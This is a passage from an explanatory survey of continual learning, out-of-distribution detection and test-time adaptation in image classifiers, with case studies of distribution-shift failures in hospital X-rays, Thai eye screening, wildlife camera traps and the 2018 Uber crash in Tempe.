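| iCaRL, 20 pictures per class | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| CODA-Prompt | 84.4% | 55.7% |
| FeCAM, class means and covariances | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| TUNA, adapters | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Miles, adapters | 89.8% | 86.9% |

The best methods stored no pictures and, with ten stages, came within about three points of full retraining. Learning two classes at a time was harder, especially for CODA-Prompt, which lost nearly 29 points. Gaps were also larger on ImageNet-R's paintings, cartoons and toys, where CODA-Prompt finished 14.2 points below full retraining after ten stages, compared with 8.5 on CIFAR-100.

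Papers often report the average accuracy over all stages instead of the final accuracy, which makes methods look better because early stages have fewer classes to confuse. *Miles* averaged 93.9% over ten stages, above the 92.9% for full retraining, but its final accuracy was three points lower than full retraining's. Over 50 stages, it had a higher average than TUNA but a lower final accuracy.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also gave these networks a large advantage. According to *Miles*, none of the test pictures were in the pretraining data, but ImageNet-21K has labelled pictures of many everyday objects, including kinds that appear in CIFAR-100. As in the tests of detectors, this pretraining helps a network learn to recognize everyday objects such as teacups, but it might not help with a newly invented product.

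Pretrained features help with new styles too. *RanPAC* (2023) combines frozen features using fixed random weights to produce thousands of new features, then computes class statistics from them. On DomainNet, where the same classes arrive in one style after another, it reached 66.6% accuracy without storing pictures, while L2P reached 40.2%. Without the random combinations, it reached 55.2%.

### Memory and computing

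Many comparisons let a method store only about 20 pictures per class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is 20,000 pictures, which *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts at about 3 gigabytes uncompressed. At the same size per picture, all 1.28 million training pictures would take about 193 gigabytes.

Storage on this scale is cheap. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives 2024 prices of under $25 a month to store a terabyte and over $30 an hour to rent a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. At those prices, an hour of training costs as much as storing all of ImageNet for about six months. Computing therefore usually limits developers more than storage does, unless privacy or a contract forces them to delete old pictures.

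Full retraining takes a lot of computation because it repeats old work. If a developer adds ten classes at a time until there are 100, and retrains on everything at each stage, the training runs cover 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 classes. These add up to 550, so the runs take 5.5 times as much computation as one run on all 100. Adding two classes at a time raises this to 25.5 times.

Replaying a larger part of the old data lies between the two. Cho and colleagues found that simple replay with plenty of stored pictures beat more elaborate methods on CIFAR-100 and took much less training time. Some of the elaborate methods enlarge the network at every stage. Adapters also add computation at test time. *Miles* passes each test picture through the modules of every stage, so after 50 stages it runs 50 sets of modules per picture.

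### When a network stops learning well

Storing everything prevents most forgetting, but a network trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training networks to distinguish two ImageNet classes, then another two, and so on through a long series of pairs. They measured accuracy only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not affect the results. By the 2,000th pair, networks trained in the ordinary way did about as well as a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. As a remedy, the researchers repeatedly reset a small number of little-used units to new random values.

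Cho and colleagues found a related problem within ten stages. As they stored more old pictures, accuracy on the newest classes fell. When they stored everything, the network also reduced its training errors more slowly than one whose weights they reset before each stage. They suggest that training on mostly old pictures does little to move the network away from its old solution. If every picture is stored, new classes make up only a tenth of the training set by the tenth stage.

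The fall in accuracy on new classes is weak evidence by itself. A network with few stored pictures is biased towards the newest labels, which raises its accuracy on them, and storing more pictures removes that bias. The slower learning is harder to explain this way. Cho and colleagues' method resets the least active weights to their pretrained values partway through each stage and averages the weights during training. It matched or beat the best existing methods with a third to a quarter of the computation.

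### Why learning new classes requires detection

Class-incremental learning contains a detection problem. Gyuhak Kim and colleagues set this out in a theorem in 2022, starting from a basic rule of probability:

P(class) = P(stage) × P(class, given the stage)

Suppose the network gives a picture of a teacup a probability of 0.6 of belonging to the second stage, whose classes are teacup and saucer. Within that stage, it gives "teacup" a probability of 0.9, so the overall probability of "teacup" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Distinguishing teacups from saucers perfectly would raise this only to 0.6, while raising the stage's probability to 0.95 would bring it to about 0.86.

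The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which turns the product into a sum. Here the loss is 0.51 for the stage plus 0.11 for the class within it, or 0.62 in total. Neither part can be negative, so the total is small only if both parts are small.

Finding the stage is a form of OOD detection. Each stage can have a detector that treats its own classes as familiar and those of all other stages as unfamiliar. If every detector is right, only the second stage's detector accepts the teacup. If the detectors are good but imperfect, dividing each score by the total gives a probability for each stage. For example, scores of 0.5 from the first stage's detector and 0.75 from the second's would give the second stage a probability of 0.75 / 1.25, or 0.6. Conversely, a network that reliably identifies the stage can serve as a detector for each one. Good class-incremental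 learning therefore requires both good detection and good classification within each stage, and the two together are enough.

This helps explain why EWC did well when told the stage and failed otherwise. However, the theorem defines "unfamiliar" more narrowly than a deployed system needs. It requires the first stage's detector to reject teacups and saucers, which the network learns about later, but doesn't require any detector to reject measuring jugs, which belong to no stage.

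### Detectors inside networks that keep learning

A shop's classifier that has learned to recognize teacups still needs to detect the next new product. Gupta, Balia and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (December 2025) with 15 continual learning methods and 14 detectors. They trained small networks on CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 stages. After each stage, the detectors had to separate the classes learned so far from those still to come.

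The table shows results with ten stages for the simplest detector, the top softmax probability. Accuracy is the average over the stages.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures so far | 76.3% | 0.745 |
| BiC, replay with a correction for bias towards new classes | 62.0% | 0.647 |
| DynamicER, a network that grows | 59.6% | 0.583 |
| iCaRL | 57.7% | 0.628 |
| Simple replay | 54.4% | 0.648 |
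| Learning without Forgetting | 45.6% | 0.613 |

Detection was mediocre even with all the pictures, and every incremental method made it worse. Among the incremental methods, higher accuracy did not reliably mean better detection. DynamicER was 14 points more accurate than Learning without Forgetting but worse at detecting new classes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for strong detection, though this comparison makes it doubtful that one is even necessary.

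Simple scores based on the network's outputs were the most reliable. The Mahalanobis distance, which compares a picture's features with stored class means, generally did badly because training on new classes changes the features and leaves the old means out of date. It did best with iCaRL, which also classifies by class means, scoring 12 points higher than it did on the network trained with all pictures. Freezing the features would keep the means up to date, but the benchmark trained its networks from scratch.

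Training the network on sample outliers gave mixed results. With ten stages, it raised the AUROC of simple replay from 0.648 to 0.717 with almost no loss of accuracy. With iCaRL, the same training reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and worsened detection. Blending fractal patterns into the training images instead raised iCaRL's accuracy to 62.0% and its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.657.

### Finding new classes without labels

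The employee who labelled the teacups had to sort through everything the detector had flagged. Category discovery is meant to reduce this work by grouping unlabelled pictures into likely classes. In the version that Sagar Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022, the unlabelled collection contains both known and new classes, as a set of flagged pictures would.

A typical method takes a pretrained network and trains it further so that pictures with the same known label get similar features. It then places a centre for each known class and each suspected new one. Labelled pictures stay with their own class, and each unlabelled picture joins the group with the nearest centre. The method then moves each centre to the average of its group's features, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

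The groups have no names, so researchers score them by matching groups to true classes in whichever way gives the most correct answers. Suppose one group contains 80 teacups and 30 jugs, and another contains 20 teacups and 70 jugs. The best match pairs the first group with teacups and the second with jugs, which makes 150 of the 200 pictures correct, or 75%. With two equally common classes, this score cannot fall below 50%, even if the grouping is random.

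A developer grouping unlabelled pictures has no true classes to check the groups against, and often doesn't know how many new classes to expect. There may also be several sensible ways to divide the same pictures. For example, photographs and drawings of teacups and jugs could be grouped by object or by style. The labelled pictures help only if they show that style doesn't matter, for instance because the known class of mugs includes both photographs and cartoons. Someone still has to inspect and name the groups, though naming two groups is much quicker than labelling 200 pictures.

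### Adapting to a new style during use

When the labels stay the same and only the style changes, a network can adjust itself to the pictures it receives, without labels. This is called test-time adaptation. Tent, a simple and widely used method, changes only the network's normalisation layers, which keep features within a standard range. It uses the average and spread of the incoming pictures in place of those from training, and adjusts the layers' scale and offset to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

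H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several labels. The cartoon mug, with probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, has an entropy of 0.90. If adaptation changes these to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the entropy drops to 0.39 and the correct label's lead grows. The method relies on the top label usually being correct.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods on a medium-sized CLIP model. Without adaptation, the model scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 25.5% on artificially damaged pictures. The best results with adaptation were 79.3%, 52.1% and 30.9%, each from a different method. One method that improved accuracy on ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on damaged pictures to 4.5%.

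Much of the benefit came from classifying several altered copies of each picture. TPT makes many cropped and altered copies, keeps the most confident predictions, and adjusts CLIP's text prompt to reduce their entropy. It scored 76.5% on ImageNet-R. ZERO, which takes a vote among the confident predictions without changing the model, scored 76.7%. When Huang and colleagues increased TPT's training from one step per picture to 20, accuracy in their test rose by about four points, but the running time increased 15-fold.

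### Adapting when unseen classes are present

Reducing entropy is a bad idea for the teacup. The network's probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03 already give a low entropy of about 0.31, and Tent would push the network to be even more certain that the teacup is a mug. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested how much harm this does by mixing equal numbers of known and unseen classes.

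On a mix of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures and damaged house numbers, Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3% but lowered the AUROC for detecting the house numbers from 0.779 to 0.700. UniEnt, a method built for such mixtures, reduces the entropy of the classifier's predictions on pictures it identifies as familiar and raises it on the rest. It reached 84.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.872.

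ImageNet was much harder. A ResNet-50 without adaptation scored 18.2% on the most heavily damaged images. The table shows accuracy on known classes when the network kept adapting as the kind of damage changed. The near classes come from ImageNet-O and the far ones from Textures.

| Method | Known classes only | Half near classes | Half far classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 9.6% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
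| UniEnt | 37.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| OSTTA | 40.6% | 38.3% | 35.2% |

Tent did worse than no adaptation even without unseen classes, probably because its errors accumulated over the long stream. UniEnt and OSTTA, which try to filter out unfamiliar pictures, roughly doubled the accuracy of the unadapted network, but their detection of unseen classes remained close to guessing. At the usual threshold, UniEnt accepted about 96% of the pictures from near classes and OSTTA about 98%.

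Li and Shelhamer also ran a test that resembles the problem of the cartoon mug and the teacup, with known objects from ImageNet-R and unseen ones from ImageNet-O. Most methods labelled about 40% of the renditions correctly, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. SoTTA, which adapts only to high-confidence pictures, was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.78. It accepted 34% of unseen objects and had an accuracy of 38.8%. But its accuracy fell to 3.9% on damaged ImageNet pictures mixed with near classes, so it is not dependable either.

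Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label allows every probability to be low, and this change often improved detection. On the renditions, it raised Tent's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 but lowered its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%.

### Clean labels and marked stages

Most class-incremental benchmarks are more orderly than the shop's stream of pictures. They divide a finished dataset into stages with correct labels and no classes in common, and they include a signal that marks the start of each stage. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* points out that most methods need this signal. EWC, for example, records the old weights when a new stage begins, and adapter methods add a module.

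Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that such stages are a poor model of real change, in which old classes return and new ones arrive gradually. The order of the classes is also often fixed. *TAP* (November 2026), a method for frozen CLIP models, and *Miles* both set the order with the random seed 1993, following earlier work. Sharing an order makes comparisons fairer, but leaves untested whether a method would do as well with a different one.

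Errors in the labels could also build up. If 5% of the employee's 500 "teacups" are really mugs, the training set contains 25 wrong labels. A random sample of 20 pictures for replay would include one mislabeled picture on average, and the network would train on it again at every later stage.

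## Failures in hospitals, wildlife surveys and on roads

Most of the experiments described so far used pictures that researchers had gathered to test a classifier. Evidence from hospitals, wildlife surveys and road trials helps show whether the same errors happen in practice and what consequences they have. It is less useful for measuring how often they happen, because people tend to investigate a system after it has failed, several things have often gone wrong at once, and the number of pictures the system handled correctly is often unknown.

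### Pneumonia detectors in new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They simulated screening with 158,323 stored X-rays, so the results didn't affect any patient's care and no doctor checked them. The table gives each model's AUROC for detecting pneumonia.

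| Training X-rays | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from one of the two large hospital systems did worse on X-rays from the other. The results for Indiana are less certain because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia.

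The network trained on both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test and 0.815 in Indiana. The higher figure is misleading because about 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within each system, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana.

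Zech and colleagues confirmed this explanation by varying the pneumonia rates in the training data. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each of the two large systems and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same in both systems, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those two systems and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network had learned to use an X-ray's origin as a clue to the diagnosis.

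Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to show where it came from.

A network can have this problem even if it is used only in the hospital that trained it. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). If the hospital swapped the scanners between departments, a pneumonia detector that relied on differences between the scanners might overestimate the risk for emergency patients.

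Pneumonia was a label at every site, so these are failures on a known class, but the sites differed in disease rates and labeling as well as in how the images looked. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray could count as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers recommend testing such networks at a variety of hospitals, under real conditions, before anyone relies on them.

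The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare the disease is. At a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the network trained on both systems also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Because the disease was rare there, only 1.3% of the flagged X-rays showed it, just as a detector of new objects raises mostly false alarms when such objects are rare. The researchers chose this threshold using Indiana's own labels, which a hospital adopting the network might not have.

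### Other hospitals and later patients

Tissue slides look different between hospitals because laboratories stain and scan them differently. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on realistic shifts, includes Camelyon17, the tissue images on which ordinary accuracy poorly predicted accuracy at a new hospital. Networks trained on slides from three Dutch hospitals detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy on other parts of the same slides and 84.9% on slides from a fourth hospital. Some of the drop may come from the new patients and slides rather than the change of hospital, since the first test reused slides from training.

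Performance can also differ between groups of patients at one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays collected between February 2020 and February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.76 on that dataset and 0.67 on a second one from the same institution, which extended to January 2022. In response, they tried retraining on the second dataset and using it to adjust the original network. They also redrew the original training set 200 times to check how much the score depended on which patients were in it.

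Similar diseases can be especially hard to tell apart on new data. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compares networks on children's X-rays from a public dataset and from a hospital in Hainan, China. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that a network identifies with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. One network scored 0.24 lower on the Hainan X-rays for bacterial pneumonia and 0.32 lower for viral pneumonia. The Hainan hospital diagnosed patients using pathogen tests as well as X-rays, so a difference in labels may explain part of the gap.

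### Eye screening in Thailand

Google tested a system in Thailand that screened photographs taken by nurses for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. The system did not have to give a result for every photograph. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Before the system was introduced, nurses had emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for the results.

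The system was much faster when it worked, but it rejected photographs that fell below a set quality standard. These made up more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the fieldwork by Beede and colleagues. The system had been trained on high-quality scans, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

This is covariate shift, since the disease was the same and only the photographs were worse. Refusing to answer may have prevented wrong diagnoses, but patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they believed some of the rejected ones showed no disease. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the threshold was too strict, because that depends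 on how many of the rejected photographs the system would have misread.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study that ran alongside the fieldwork and covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists reviewed every image as a further safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying retinopathy that threatened the patient's sight. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients to specialists, but this figure includes patients with disease or poor eyesight as well as those with unusable photographs, so it does not measure how often the system abstained.

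Better photography can reduce refusals. In a US study of retinal screening reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care clinics were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics employed a photographer trained in eye imaging, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The clinics may have differed in other ways too, so training the assistants might not close the whole gap.

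Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the system and the clinics. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to train on data that reflect the variety of real patients and the quality of real images. It also reports that Google's eye-screening system has screened more than 200,000 patients. That figure is evidence of wide use but not reliability, because it does not separate correct results from wrong ones or from refusals.

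*WILDS* cites earlier findings that abstention rates are hard to keep at the intended level under distribution shift, and that a model's confidence estimates can drift over time. A clinic that plans for a few referrals a day could therefore receive many more after a change of camera or staff.

### Animals in front of new cameras

Wildlife researchers use camera traps, which take a burst of pictures when they detect movement or heat. Each camera stays in one place, so its background changes little, and no photographer chooses the moment or the angle. The pictures are therefore a good test of whether a classifier recognises the animal or relies on the background.

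Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. The table shows the share of animals it mislabelled.

| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
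| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate more than doubled at new cameras in every row. Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors at both familiar and new cameras, but the network still did much worse at new ones, so background is unlikely to be the only cause. Lighting also varied between sites, and some cameras used infrared while others used a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably explains little of the difference.

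These errors are on known classes, because Beery and colleagues deliberately kept to one region with the same species throughout. They used no detector to withhold doubtful labels. In ordinary surveys, biologists sort the pictures by hand, work that a classifier is supposed to save them.

*WILDS* has a larger test, with 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries and 182 labels, including one for empty pictures. Its main measure is the F1 score averaged over all the labels, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. On a scale from 0 to 100, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 47.0 on pictures from familiar cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new ones.

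Accuracy over all pictures fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About 35% of the pictures were empty, and a few common animals made up many of the rest, so a network can keep a high accuracy while misidentifying rare species. Those rare species may be the main reason for putting up the cameras in a conservation survey.

Accuracy also varied a lot between groups of new cameras. On a second group, which the researchers used to choose settings, the same network was 62.7% accurate, nearly nine points lower than on the main group. Testing a classifier at a handful of new survey sites may therefore give a poor estimate of its accuracy at others.

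Special training methods did not solve the problem. One method, CORAL, trains a network to produce similar features for pictures from different cameras. It scored 32.8 at new cameras, while ordinary training scored 31.0, and the gain is too small to be convincing. Giving every label equal weight in training lowered the score to 26.2, and two other methods also scored below ordinary training.

Part of a drop like this can occur because the new sites are harder, even for a network trained there. *WILDS* gives the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the new region, the heads are harder to pick out, and the program would do worse there whatever its training data. The cleanest comparison would test two networks on the same new pictures, one trained in the old region and one in the new, but it needs many labelled pictures from the new region.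 The camera-trap test does not include this comparison. *WILDS* divided the cameras at random and argues that the gap is large enough that some of it would remain under such a comparison.

### Species missing from the list

*WILDS* removed test pictures of any species missing from the training set, so its camera-trap scores don't measure how classifiers handle unseen species. A real survey can't exclude those species. If an animal from one of them walks past a camera and the classifier gives it the closest known label, the survey misses that animal and falsely records another.

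*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) combined the two problems by testing classifiers in a new region whose species only partly matched those in training. It concludes that the best methods of the time could not handle this combination. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapsed in a new region, and attributes this to both the backgrounds and the unseen species. Neither result separates the two causes, so neither gives an error rate for unseen species alone.

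Their remedy begins with a detector that finds animals of any kind without naming the species. It can mark a species that was not in its training data because it only has to tell animals from background. People then label a fairly small set of pictures from the new region, and the developer uses them to train a classifier for the local species. This avoids labelling local animals as species from another region's list, but people have to label pictures for every region, and the classifier still can't name a species that nobody has labelled.

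Researchers are still working on getting classifiers to perform well when moved between regions. *WildIng* (2026) tests a model on camera-trap pictures from African savanna, with 46 classes, and from the American Southwest, with 16. The African pictures are crops of single animals, each detected by software with at least 70% confidence. This leaves out groups of animals and those that the detector could barely find, so good results on these crops would not guarantee good results on everything a camera records.

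### The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded. Classification was only one part of this software, a detection and tracking system that combined lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras to find objects, label them and predict where they would go.

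The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
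| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels were dangerous because whenever an object's label changed, the system predicted its path without using its earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept discarding the evidence of her movement.

An "unknown" label makes a system safer only if the system then acts cautiously. The car's system labelled unknown objects "other", but it assumed they were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

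The case is closest to a failure on a known class, since "pedestrian" was one of the available labels. The example is imperfect because a person pushing a bicycle partly fits two labels, and nearly all the recorded labels came from lidar instead of photographs. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the system's design, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

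Several safeguards also failed or were missing. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and in late 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

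That one person was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision. It also blames Uber's poor supervision and weak safety culture. The specialists in the Thai study had to review every image, whereas the operator had to stay alert for rare errors through long uneventful periods. The investigators describe her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

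The recorded data cover each step of the crash, so the investigation is useful evidence of how a labelling error can lead to harm. One crash can't show how often the system mislabelled pedestrians, because that would require a count of all the pedestrians it encountered, including those it labelled correctly.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. The company also removed the one-second delay and left the factory-fitted emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence about how the software would handle other unusual cases, since the engineers knew about this one when they made the changes.

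Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited the cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.
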